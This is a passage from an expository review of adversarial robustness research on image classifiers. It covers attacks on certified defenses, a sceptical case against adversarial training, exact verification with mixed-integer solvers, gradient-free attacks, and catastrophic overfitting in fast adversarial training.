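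Against randomized smoothing, the attack averages the loss over 400 noisy copies of an image and pushes them all towards the same wrong class. The smoothed classifier then chooses that class by a large majority, so the altered image gets a large certified radius. For example, one altered photograph of a black swan was certified as a hook. The attack succeeded on every image where the classifier didn't abstain.

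On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger average radii than the originals at all four noise levels, for example 0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5. Ghiasi and colleagues describe this as the general pattern, but their ImageNet results are more mixed. The altered images' average radius was almost the same as the originals' at σ = 0.25 (0.31 against 0.30) and clearly smaller at σ = 0.5 (0.38 against 0.61) and σ = 1 (0.64 against 1.04). They tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes per image on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

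Despite the paper's title, the attack does not make any certificate false. The certificate for the altered swan correctly guarantees that small further changes won't alter the answer "hook". The certificate for the original swan covers only a small region around it, and the altered image lies outside that region. Ghiasi and colleagues say that the certificates remain technically correct. Their attack fools anyone who treats a large radius as evidence that an image is genuine or that its label is right.

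*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses certificates to guide attacks. Since a certificate rules out adversarial examples within its radius, an attacker can skip that region and search just beyond it. The paper reports that this approach produced the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%. These examples lie outside the certified regions of the images they started from, so they don't contradict any certificate.

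### Does certification provide security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, argue from such results that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. They mainly point out that a certificate gives a lower limit on the distance to the nearest image with a different predicted class, whether or not the current prediction is correct. Researchers know the true labels of their test images, so they count only correct predictions toward certified accuracy. In deployment the true label is unknown, and a certificate looks the same on an unaltered image as on one that an attacker has already changed. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which would receive a certificate everywhere but be useless.

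This objection is sound against treating certificates as an attack detector, but weaker against certified accuracy as a measure of a defense. The constant classifier would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, because only one image in ten belongs to the class it always returns. If a system classifies an original image correctly and certifies it out to some radius in a given norm, an attacker who starts from that image and stays within that radius can't change the answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that this guarantee holds.

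Real attackers need not stay within the certified norm and budget, and a certificate in one norm may give little protection in another. Cullen and colleagues also mention rotations and shifts, which change many pixel values by large amounts without making the picture look suspicious. Adversarial training has the same limitation, and it comes with no proof of robustness even within the norm and budget used in training.

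They also recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, because attackers can use them to guide attacks. This could help against outsiders who can only query the system, but it helps very little under the white-box assumption, because an attacker who has the weights and knows the method can calculate the radius.

Cullen and colleagues' strongest accusation is that certificates may amount to "security theater". They fear that the word "guarantee" will persuade organisations to neglect other protections. They answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by saying that this false confidence could outweigh the gain. That depends on how people interpret certificates, but they present no evidence on this and list it as a question for future research.

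## A sceptical explanation: modest claims, strong self-testing and selection

A sceptic could argue that adversarial training survived because of how its claims were made and tested, rather than because of the method itself, as the explanations so far suggest. Researchers call a defense broken when an attack pushes its accuracy far below the published figure, so survival depends on that figure as well as on the network. Designers who publish accuracy under the strongest attack they know leave little room for a further drop, even if their defense is poor, while those who publish accuracy under a weak attack leave much more. In the extreme case, no attack could break an undefended classifier published with a claim of 0% robust accuracy.

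### Two defenses at the same budget

Cascade adversarial training comes closest to that extreme. It is one of the two defenses whose figures Athalye and colleagues could not lower in 2018. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) attacked each of their CIFAR-10 networks in several ways. Their strongest test was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. They ran it on 100 test images and counted those for which it had to exceed the budget to fool the network.

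| Training method | Unaltered images | One step, budget 16 | Five steps, budget 4 | Carlini–Wagner, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial training | 92.3% | 95.2% | 9.2% | 4 of 100 |
| Ensemble (one-step examples, some made on ordinary networks) | 91.3% | 54.5% | 38.3% | 16 of 100 |
| Cascade | 91.5% | 69.1% | 42.5% | 15 of 100 |

The ensemble and cascade networks in the table also had an extra training term that keeps their internal representations of an image and its attacked version close together. Athalye and colleagues report 16% for cascade training in their text and 15% in their table; 16% is the ensemble network's score. With 100 images, either figure could be off by about seven points.

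Na and colleagues could have claimed 69%, 42% or 15% for the cascade network, depending on which result they reported. If they had published only the five-step result, a later attacker could have reduced the figure from 42% to about 15% and listed cascade training among the failed defenses. It survived because they ran the stronger attack themselves and published the result.

By contrast, *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018), from the same conference, modified a network that had already been through ordinary training. Each time the network runs, stochastic activation pruning (SAP) draws neurons at random in every layer, favouring those with large activations. It switches off the rest and scales up the drawn neurons to compensate. The final answer is an average over several runs.

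Most of Dhillon and colleagues' tests used a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues wrote that these were the only tests, but Dhillon and colleagues also ran a four-step iterative attack at a budget of 4. It left the undefended network 31.0% accurate and the SAP network 76.7% accurate. Adversarial examples made on the undefended network reduced the SAP network's accuracy further, to 50.8%. Ignoring the defense therefore worked much better than attacking it, which is a warning sign of masked gradients. Dhillon and colleagues noticed the gap and attributed it to the noise and computation involved in attacking a random network.

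Testing took a lot of computation. For the iterative attack they averaged only ten random draws per gradient. A gradient averaged over 100 draws, as in their one-step tests, took about 0.6 hours for 512 images on eight GPUs, so four steps on all 10,000 test images would have taken about two days. Running PGD on an ordinary network takes far less computation, so Mądry and colleagues could easily test their own defense thoroughly.

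### The attack on SAP that did not work

The 0% that Athalye and colleagues reported for SAP, after averaging gradients over ten draws, was also wrong. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, found that the 2018 attack had targeted a faulty copy of the defense. Carlini, who takes sole responsibility for the error, had left out the averaging over several runs. To bring accuracy on unaltered images back to about 83%, he had to double the number of draws in each layer. In a large layer, the original number of draws switches off a neuron of average activation about 37% of the time. Doubling it cuts this to about 14%, so the copy behaved much more like an undefended network than SAP does.

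Once Dhillon and Carlini had corrected the mistake, the 2018 attack failed. Even with over 10,000 steps, it produced the attacker's chosen wrong class on fewer than half of the images. Adversarial examples made on the undefended network succeeded against the defense 70% of the time. They therefore used BPDA, substituting the undefended network on the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0.1% at a budget of about 8.

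The original verdict was right, but for two years it rested on an attack that did not work against the real defense. Some other defenses listed as broken may also have been judged by faulty attacks, since an attacker who has to rebuild a defense may build a weaker one. Dhillon and Carlini say they found the error only because both sides had released their code.

### An easy target

When Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper, the designers of only four of the nine defenses had released complete code. Mądry and colleagues were among them, and they went further than the others. Their classifier has no random parts, so every attacker who submits the same image gets the same answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) also opened the MNIST challenge, which anyone could enter by emailing altered digits. They published the training code, the architecture and a SHA-256 digest of the secret weights.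 After they released the weights in October 2017, anyone could use the digest to check that these were the weights people had been attacking.

A sceptic can argue that this is why the published numbers hardly changed. If a network is easy to attack properly, its designers can measure its robustness almost as well as anyone else and will publish roughly the right number. On this view, the challenge record shows that Mądry and colleagues built a defense that was easy to measure. Researchers may never have properly measured other defenses, good or bad.

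Releasing code did not by itself protect a defense. Three other defenses also had complete public code in time for the 2018 study, and Athalye and colleagues broke all three.

### Selection by name and by rule

"Adversarial training" is a loose label. When a variant fails, critics can blame its change to the recipe rather than adversarial training itself, and if people use the term only for the versions that lasted, then adversarial training lasts by definition. In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, Mądry and colleagues' network keeps 44.04% accuracy under attack, while feature-scattering-based, interpolation and bilateral adversarial training keep 36.64%, 36.45% and 29.35%. The one-step network in the table above, with 4 images out of 100, was also adversarially trained.

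The remedy is to define adversarial training before looking at results. For image classifiers, anyone could have defined it in 2017 as training on multi-step PGD examples with the original loss, and networks trained that way have held up. The film-review classifier trained with PGD showed that this success does not carry over to every kind of data.

Croce and colleagues restrict the RobustBench leaderboard to classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same answer every time and run no optimization loop when classifying an image. Randomness makes gradients noisy and changes the answer from run to run, so robust accuracy has to be defined differently. An optimization loop greatly increases the computation needed for the gradient. They know of no standard attack that works across all the excluded types of defense, so they excluded these defenses to keep the scores reliable.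 They acknowledge that the restrictions could bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them when better tests exist.

The rules exclude randomized smoothing, which has a proof of robustness, along with many defenses that have no such proof. Adversarially trained networks fill the top of the ranking, but the ranking compares only defenses that a standard attack can test. Evidence on the excluded defenses has to come from attacks tailored to each one.

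The studies behind this evidence also selected which defenses to attack. Athalye and colleagues left out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed robustness only against attackers without access to the model. Tramèr and colleagues drew on papers accepted at three leading conferences and kept only one defense for each idea. They kept to their initial list of thirteen whatever the attacks achieved, so they did not choose defenses for being easy to break. Still, breaking all thirteen doesn't give an estimate of how often published defenses fail. Plain adversarial training was not among the thirteen, and Mądry is one of the paper's four authors.

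### What the sceptic still has to explain

Modest claims and thorough testing can explain why a defense's reported accuracy under attack fell by only a few points, but not why 44% remained. An honest designer of an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier would also have published a figure that survived, and that figure would have been about zero. Cascade training's figure survived despite being low, but the challenge networks kept far more accuracy than cascade training did.

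Not all the claims were modest. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues claimed more than 89% accuracy under attack, and later attacks lowered that by less than two points. They also wrote boldly that their findings "suggest that secure neural networks are within reach". They were modest only in their choice of figure, since for CIFAR-10 they put forward the 46% from their strongest attack rather than the higher score against FGSM.

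Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defenses whose code was public or available on request. All thirteen still lost much of their claimed accuracy, and most turned out to add no robustness. A sceptic can fairly reply that the designers' tests were poor, since many had reused an attack built for an older defense, and Tramèr and colleagues needed only well-known tools to do better. But stronger tests before publication would only have revealed the same weaknesses sooner, leaving the designers with accurate claims and, in most cases, no defense worth publishing.

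A better comparison holds the designers constant. One group published its new training loss with and without adversarial training and tested both versions itself. When Croce and Hein evaluated them with AutoAttack, only the adversarially trained version withstood the attack. This is only one pair, and the other defense that Croce and Hein tested with and without adversarial training failed in both cases.

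Selection in hindsight is a more serious worry. Researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples by 2021, and with that many attempts, a few defenses might look good for a while by luck. But Athalye and colleagues had already singled out Mądry and colleagues' method in 2018, before most of the attacks on the challenge networks. If the method had only been lucky, the later attacks should have greatly reduced the networks' accuracy, but each network lost about one percentage point.

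Openness also makes their survival better evidence than the survival of a defense few people could attack. Croce and colleagues note that researchers routinely try new attacks on Mądry and colleagues' networks and on TRADES. Cascade training has had much less attention, and it does not appear among the 99 models in RobustBench's ranking. But Croce and colleagues also warn that some attacks may now be overfitted to these few networks, and in 2021 the three best attacks on the CIFAR-10 challenge network differed by only 0.03 and 0.04 points. The evidence is therefore stronger for those networks than for adversarial training in general, which is why AutoAttack's results on dozens of other models matter.

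Exact verification is a check that does not depend on reputation. On a small network, a solver can compute the true robust accuracy. If the accuracy measured under an attack is close to that value, neither a carefully chosen claim nor loose naming can explain the agreement.

### What would change each side's mind

A sceptic would need a fair trial to be convinced. Researchers would choose a set of defenses by their ideas, before knowing any results, and ask the designers to test each one as hard as Mądry and colleagues tested theirs. The designers would then release fixed weights for others to attack for several years. If the adversarially trained networks kept tens of percentage points of accuracy under attack and the others fell to nearly zero, modest claims and selection could not explain the difference. Tramèr and colleagues' study comes closest to such a trial, but it did not include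 equal testing beforehand or years of open attack.

The case for crediting adversarial training would weaken if a defense with neither adversarial training nor a proof of robustness kept about 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same kind of adaptive testing. It would also weaken if a new attack cut the challenge network's accuracy from 44% to, say, 30%, or if exact solvers showed that PGD badly overstates the robustness of small adversarially trained networks. Another reason for doubt would be if, across a large sample of defenses, the strength of the designers' own tests predicted which ones kept substantial accuracy and the training method did not.

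## How much weakness could attacks have missed?

If the true robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks were far below the accuracy measured under existing attacks, a better attack could still break adversarial training, as earlier attacks broke most other defenses. Researchers have partly tested this by using exact solvers on small adversarially trained networks.

### How an exact solver works

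A ReLU unit is off when its input is negative, and it then outputs zero. Otherwise it is on and passes its input through unchanged. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network's class scores are linear functions of the image. Finding the worst allowed image is then a linear program, which software solves quickly, so the hard part is searching over the on/off choices.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, put both parts into a single problem in which some variables may take only whole values. Suppose a unit has output y and an input x that always lies between l and h. They add a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and require

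$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le h\,a,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

If a is 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0, and the second then allows only inputs of zero or less. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x, and the first allows only inputs of zero or more. Together the conditions reproduce the ReLU exactly. For each test image, the verifier then does the following:

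1. It computes the range of inputs that each ReLU can receive across all allowed versions of the image. It starts with interval arithmetic and uses slower, tighter methods only where the interval contains zero.
2. It fixes every ReLU whose range lies entirely on one side of zero. Such a unit is stable and needs no on/off variable.
3. It adds the conditions that every pixel stays within ε of its original value and within the valid scale.
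4. It searches for an image that satisfies all the conditions and gives some wrong class a higher score than the correct one.

With enough time, for any test image, the solver will either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists, which means the image is robust.

The two-input network that interval bounds could not certify is a small example of this. Its first unit is always on, so the solver only has to consider the second unit being on or off. The lowest possible score is positive in both cases, so the solver would certify the input.

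### Why large networks are out of reach

Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases. One of Tjeng and colleagues' networks had 400 ReLUs, of which about 55 were unstable for a typical digit, and 55 on/off choices have about 36 quadrillion combinations. Solvers skip most of them by first letting each choice take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program with looser limits. If even this looser problem has no solution, the solver can discard every combination it covers. For most digits this gave an answer immediately, but one digit took more than 100,000 linear programs. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs.

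Verification time depends more on the number of unstable units than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same 4,804 ReLUs. The one with certified training, which minimises a provable upper limit on the worst loss, had about 121 unstable units per digit and took 3.5 seconds per digit to verify. The one with PGD training had about 546 and took 136 seconds, even with a 20-minute limit on each digit. The largest network they verified had 107,496 ReLUs, but it also came from certified training, and fewer than 2,000 of its units were unstable. Networks with PGD training, whose true robustness is in question, are therefore especially hard to verify.

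### What the solvers found

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured how much an attacker has to change an image of a digit to get a chosen wrong answer. They trained a network with three layers of 24 units, once normally and once with PGD adversarial training. For ten test digits and each of the nine wrong labels, they took an adversarial example from the Carlini–Wagner attack and used the exact solver Reluplex to check whether a closer one existed. They repeated the check, narrowing the range each time, until they had found the smallest distance to within 0.001.

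Reluplex finished 35 of the 90 searches on both networks. In these, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.039 for the ordinary network and 0.165 for the adversarially trained one, 4.2 times as far. No future attack can find closer examples in these searches. But in 7 of the 35, adversarial training brought the nearest example closer, by 12.8% on average.

The experiment also tested whether adversarial training works by misleading gradient attacks. If it did, the Carlini–Wagner attack should have missed the nearest example by a wider margin on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one. The attack was about equally good on both. The exact examples were on average 12% closer than the attack's on the ordinary network and 11% closer on the adversarially trained one. The attack did much worse on some digits. For a 9 on the adversarially trained network,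 the exact examples were between 21% and 47% closer. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction, and Carlini and colleagues found that random steps before the attack helped little.

Ten digits and a tiny network are thin evidence, and the 35 searches may have been the easier ones. Tjeng and colleagues used the whole test set of 10,000 digits, and some photographs too:

| Network | Training | Budget | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy |
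|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 400 ReLUs | PGD | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% |
| Digits, 4,804 ReLUs | PGD | 0.1 | 95.90% | 92.79% to 95.79% |
| Digits, 4,804 ReLUs | Certified | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| Digits, 4,804 ReLUs | Certified | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| Digits, 4,804 ReLUs | Certified | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| Digits, 4,804 ReLUs | Certified | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 107,496 ReLUs | Certified | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40% to 22.71% |

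A range means the solver ran out of time on some images. The first row is the most direct evidence available for adversarial training. PGD overstated that network's robust accuracy by 0.71 percentage points, or 71 digits out of 10,000. On the second network, PGD overstated it by between 0.11 and 3.11 points.

PGD missed more as the budget grew, and at 0.4 it overstated the accuracy by almost ten points. The MNIST challenge uses a budget of 0.3, but those rows come from certified training, so the pattern may not carry over to PGD training. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD from a single random start nearly always succeeded when a digit's closest adversarial example lay well inside the budget, but its success rate fell sharply when that example lay close to the limit. They point out that someone could make a network look robust by training it so that its closest adversarial examples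 lie just inside the budget.

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network partly fits this profile, since its accuracy under PGD drops sharply just beyond a budget of 0.3. A single run of PGD is therefore a poor test of it. Restarts and better attacks have since brought its accuracy 4.5 points below what a single run measured, a larger gap than PGD missed at 0.3 in the table. The later attacks may have found most of what the first run missed, but confirming this would require an exact result for that network.

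### Searching without gradients

For larger networks, researchers have relied on attacks that don't use gradients. These attacks can't prove that an image is robust, but they fail for different reasons than PGD does, so surviving both is better evidence of robustness than surviving either alone. Croce and Hein note that two attacks can leave the same accuracy and still succeed on different images, so comparing only the total scores isn't enough.

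Uesato and colleagues ran a gradient-free attack on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network and found almost nothing that PGD had missed. The same attack, with up to 100 steps and 8,192 random directions per step, reduced PixelDefend to 10% accuracy and a defense based on JPEG compression to 0%. Because the attack could break defenses with hidden gradients, its failure to beat PGD is more informative. Uesato and colleagues still called the result "far from conclusive".

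Their attack estimates a gradient by making small random changes, so a flat loss could defeat it too. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, avoid estimating a gradient at all. Their attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, works as follows under the ℓ∞ norm:

1. Start by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour value shifted up or down by the full budget.
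2. Choose a square at a random position and, separately for each colour channel, shift the whole square up or down by the full budget.
3. Keep the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the best wrong class, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the network gives a wrong answer or the queries run out.

Since each pixel jumps from one end of its allowed range to the other, the attack can cross regions where the loss is flat and PGD has no gradient to follow. Changing square blocks of pixels works well against image classifiers because the classifiers' first layers respond to small square patches. On an undefended ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average when it changed squares with one sign per colour channel, compared with 401 when it changed randomly chosen pixels with random signs.

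Square Attack does well on networks that hide their gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on two digit classifiers trained with penalties on their class scores. One run of PGD left them 62.4% and 70.6% accurate, while one run of Square Attack left them 6.1% and 2.6% accurate, close to what PGD achieved with 10,000 restarts. But on the CIFAR-10 challenge network, Square Attack was about eight points weaker than AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, as one would expect if that network's gradients are sound.

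### The MNIST network hides some of its gradients

On the MNIST challenge network, by contrast, Square Attack, which uses only the network's scores, beat PGD, which uses its weights. Square Attack left the network 88.25% accurate after 50 runs of 20,000 queries each, compared with 89.62% for 50 restarts of PGD on the leaderboard that Mądry and colleagues kept. Such a result is one of the five warning signs of hidden gradients. Square Attack also set a new record on an MNIST network trained with TRADES, leaving it 92.58% accurate, compared with 93.33% for the best white-box attack.

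Part of the difference is effort, since Square Attack made a million queries per digit and the PGD entry took 5,000 gradient steps. With the far larger number of restarts that Gowal and colleagues used, plain PGD came within four digits of Square Attack's result, so the network's gradients are still of some use to an attack, even though they guide it poorly.

The likely cause is thresholding in the network's first layer, which leaves dark pixels with a gradient of zero. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) explains that the effect depends on the attacker's norm. For an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3, the zero gradient is accurate because no allowed change can push a black pixel past the threshold.

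This protection is real for handwritten digits. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that rounding each pixel to black or white made a network without adversarial training about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' network. A change of 0.3 can't push a nearly black pixel past the halfway point, so rounding removes it. Photographs have pixels of every brightness, many of them close to a rounding boundary, and similar defenses failed on them. The MNIST figures are therefore weaker evidence for adversarial training than they look, because a simple trick that works on few other images can match them.

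The thresholds hide real adversarial examples when the attacker has an ℓ2 budget. With a budget of 2.5, the attacker can turn six black pixels completely white, since the square root of six is about 2.45. Each of those pixels would pass the threshold and change the network's internal values. But the gradient at a black pixel is still zero, so PGD gets no sign that changing it would help. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the result on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network:

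| ℓ2 budget | PGD, one run | PGD, 100 restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues tested the network with PGD and concluded that it stayed fairly accurate even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. That claim failed in the same way as the claims made for defenses with obfuscated gradients, although nobody had deliberately put an obstacle into the network. It was a secondary claim about a norm they hadn't trained for, and their main claim, about ℓ∞, held.

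The same mechanism can also mislead training. The ℓ∞-trained network in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* had a lower loss against gradient-based ℓ2 attacks than a network trained on those attacks, so hiding the gradient reduced the training loss more than becoming robust did. Networks trained only on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks (ℓ1 measures the total size of all the changes) didn't hide their gradients and seem to be genuinely robust to those attacks. Networks trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together used thresholds to resist the ℓ∞ attacks, which masked their gradients for the other two. Training on the worst case that PGD can find therefore doesn't guarantee real robustness, even with a strong multi-step attack.

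Researchers haven't established how much of this is due to the thresholds. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* found that networks with thresholding filters were often vulnerable to gradient-free attacks, but some networks with more of these filters held up better than networks with fewer.

### The missing floor on CIFAR-10

None of these exact results covers a PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10. Both of the CIFAR-10 networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified came from certified training. In the first group of wide layers in Mądry and colleagues' wide network, a single layer has 163,840 ReLUs (160 filters, each producing a 32-by-32 grid of outputs), which is more than the largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified has in total.

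Conservative methods run faster but give weak results on networks not trained for them. For the PGD-trained 400-ReLU network, the best earlier method could guarantee only 84.59% robust accuracy, while the true figure was 90.26%. On small networks with ordinary training, the best provable distance was less than half the true one, and the gap widened with depth. These methods are therefore likely to prove very little about a network with dozens of layers. Bounds from proofs come close to those from attacks only on networks trained to be provable, such as the CROWN-IBP model.

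These proofs allow the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 challenge network to be anything from 0 to 44.04%. A value near zero would require attackers to have missed adversarial examples for about 4,400 of the 10,000 test images. The largest miss that Tjeng and colleagues found was just under ten percentage points, for a simple PGD attack on digits with a budget of 0.4. On their CIFAR-10 network, with the usual budget of 8/255, PGD missed about one point. The challenge network has also faced much stronger attacks, including gradient-free ones.

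A modest further drop in accuracy is much more plausible. Carlini and colleagues found digits for which the gradient led away from the nearest adversarial example and random steps didn't correct this. If the same happens with some images on a large network, PGD could miss their adversarial examples even with restarts, and a random search over 3,072 pixel values might not do any better.

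## When the inner attack is weak or the loss is altered

An attack that misses adversarial examples does more harm during training than during testing. In a test, it only makes the network look more robust than it is. During training, it also chooses the images the network learns from, so the network never learns to handle the examples the attack misses. Many published variants of adversarial training keep the basic loop but use a weaker inner attack or a different loss. Some of these lost most of their claimed robustness, and comparing them with the variants that held up shows whether the min-max objective is enough on its own.

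### Training on a single step

FGSM, the inner attack that needs the least computation, takes one step of the full budget. Mądry and colleagues trained networks with it on digits and photographs. With large budgets, the networks learned to classify FGSM examples but did poorly on unaltered images and had no robustness to PGD. FGSM produces a very restricted set of images, which a network can overfit. It also uses the correct label to calculate its step, so the step can reveal the label to the network, a problem known as label leaking. With smaller budgets, FGSM found nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD, so it was a reasonable attack to train against.

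*Ensemble Adversarial Training* attributes the failure to the one-step objective having two very different solutions. The training loss is low if every allowed image has a low loss, which is what the designer wants. It is also low if the loss surface bends so that the single step lands on a harmless image. Training can't distinguish the two because it measures the loss only where the step lands.

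Suppose an attacker may change one pixel by up to 8. The loss is 0.3 at the original value, 0.1 at −8 and 2.3 at +8.

1. The loss slopes upward at the original value, so FGSM moves the pixel to +8 and the network trains on an image with a loss of 2.3.
2. The network could learn to classify that image correctly, which would make it more robust.
3. Alternatively, the weights could shift so that the loss tilts slightly the other way near the original value, falling from 0.32 at −1 to 0.28 at +1 before it climbs to 2.3 at +8.
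4. The slope at the original value now points down, so FGSM moves the pixel to −8, where the loss is 0.1.

The training loss has fallen from 2.3 to 0.1, but the model is as vulnerable as before to the image at +8. A PGD run that starts above +1 still reaches it.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* found this bending in an ImageNet network that other researchers had trained against a one-step attack. The one-step attack reached 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary network of the same design, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradients were longer on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10) but pointed in directions that did not help the attack, so the loss had not simply become flat.

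The adversarially trained network misclassified 26.6% of images when the one-step attack used its own gradients, and 36.3% when the attack used a different, undefended network. Training had weakened the attack, and examples made on the trained network were also less effective against other networks. One undefended network misclassified 39.2% of the examples made on the ordinary network but only 31.1% of those made on the adversarially trained one.

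To fix this, the paper added adversarial examples made on other networks, whose weights stay fixed, so training can't weaken the examples. This helped against attackers without access to the model. Mądry and colleagues point out that PGD with full access still reliably fools networks trained this way.

### Sudden collapse

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that one-step training can work if each attack starts from a random point inside the budget. They trained networks of the same moderate size on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8, then attacked them with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starts. The last column below gives the typical size of the changes each network trained on, using a formula that Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) derived in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*.

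| Inner attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Typical change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 8.0 |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8.0 |
| One step of 8 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 6.5 |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 7.1 |
| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 8.0 |
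| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | |

The best one-step network trained in 12 minutes, compared with 69 for the PGD network, and its robustness was less than five points lower. But two of the one-step networks ended with no robustness at all. In this failure, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, the network becomes partly robust early in training and then suddenly loses all its robustness to PGD.

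Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one network through the collapse. Around the 23rd pass through the training images, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A designer who monitored only FGSM would have seen a sudden improvement. Until the collapse, the loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Collapse also happens with other one-step attacks, as *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) showed with a one-step version of DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.

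To measure how far the loss surface had bent, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used gradient alignment. This is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point η within the budget around it:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big].$$

If the loss is linear throughout the allowed region (local linearity), the gradient is the same everywhere in it, so the alignment is 1 and a single step finds the worst case exactly. If the gradients are at right angles to each other, the alignment is 0 and the gradient at the original image gives almost no information about the rest of the region. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data.

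Networks start training with high alignment because of how their weights are randomly initialized, which is why one-step training works at first. A few weights can be enough to destroy that alignment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained a network with a single layer of four filters at a budget of 10, and it collapsed in the same way. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies small random noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the others. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify specific filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

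### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by giving the network more varied examples. FGSM from the original image changes every pixel value by exactly the full budget, so the network never sees smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD as the inner attack and then increasing every pixel's change to the full budget. The networks trained on these examples kept 50.64% accuracy under attack, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the lack of variety did no harm.

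They argued instead that a random start makes the total change smaller. With a budget ε and a step of size α from a random start, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}.$$

For a budget of 8, this gives 6.5 for a step of 8, 7.1 for a step of 10, and the full 8 for a step of 16, which always reaches the edge of the allowed range because that range is 16 wide. A linear prediction is more accurate over a shorter distance, so smaller changes keep FGSM closer to the true worst case. In Wong and colleagues' results, only the one-step networks trained on full-sized changes collapsed.

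Andriushchenko and Flammarion then removed the randomness and simply shortened the step from 8 to 7. These networks kept 45.35%, against 45.60% with a random start. (They stopped both early, to avoid any collapse.)

Shorter steps only delay collapse to larger budgets. With a random start, one-step training worked up to a budget of 9 instead of 6, but at 10 its accuracy under attack was 0%. At a budget of 16, even with early stopping, its accuracy under attack was 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for training with ten PGD steps. Training with two PGD steps also collapsed, though at larger budgets than FGSM did. Using several steps therefore doesn't guarantee against collapse, which depends on whether the attack can still follow the loss surface over the distance it has to cover.

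### Remedies and later explanations

If bending causes the collapse, penalizing it should prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as gradient alignment falls. One-step training with GradAlign did not collapse at budgets up to 32, or in runs of up to 200 passes through the data, and came close to PGD training. It took about three times as long as plain one-step training because the penalty requires differentiating the gradients themselves. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) avoids this extra computation by adding random noise to the training images. The paper compared four ways of altering training images, and only noise increased local linearity.

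*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, before a collapse, a few training images already have a lower loss after the inner attack than before it. The same thing happens to the single pixel above when FGSM moves it to −8. The paper reports that penalizing these "abnormal" examples eliminates the collapse with very little extra computation.

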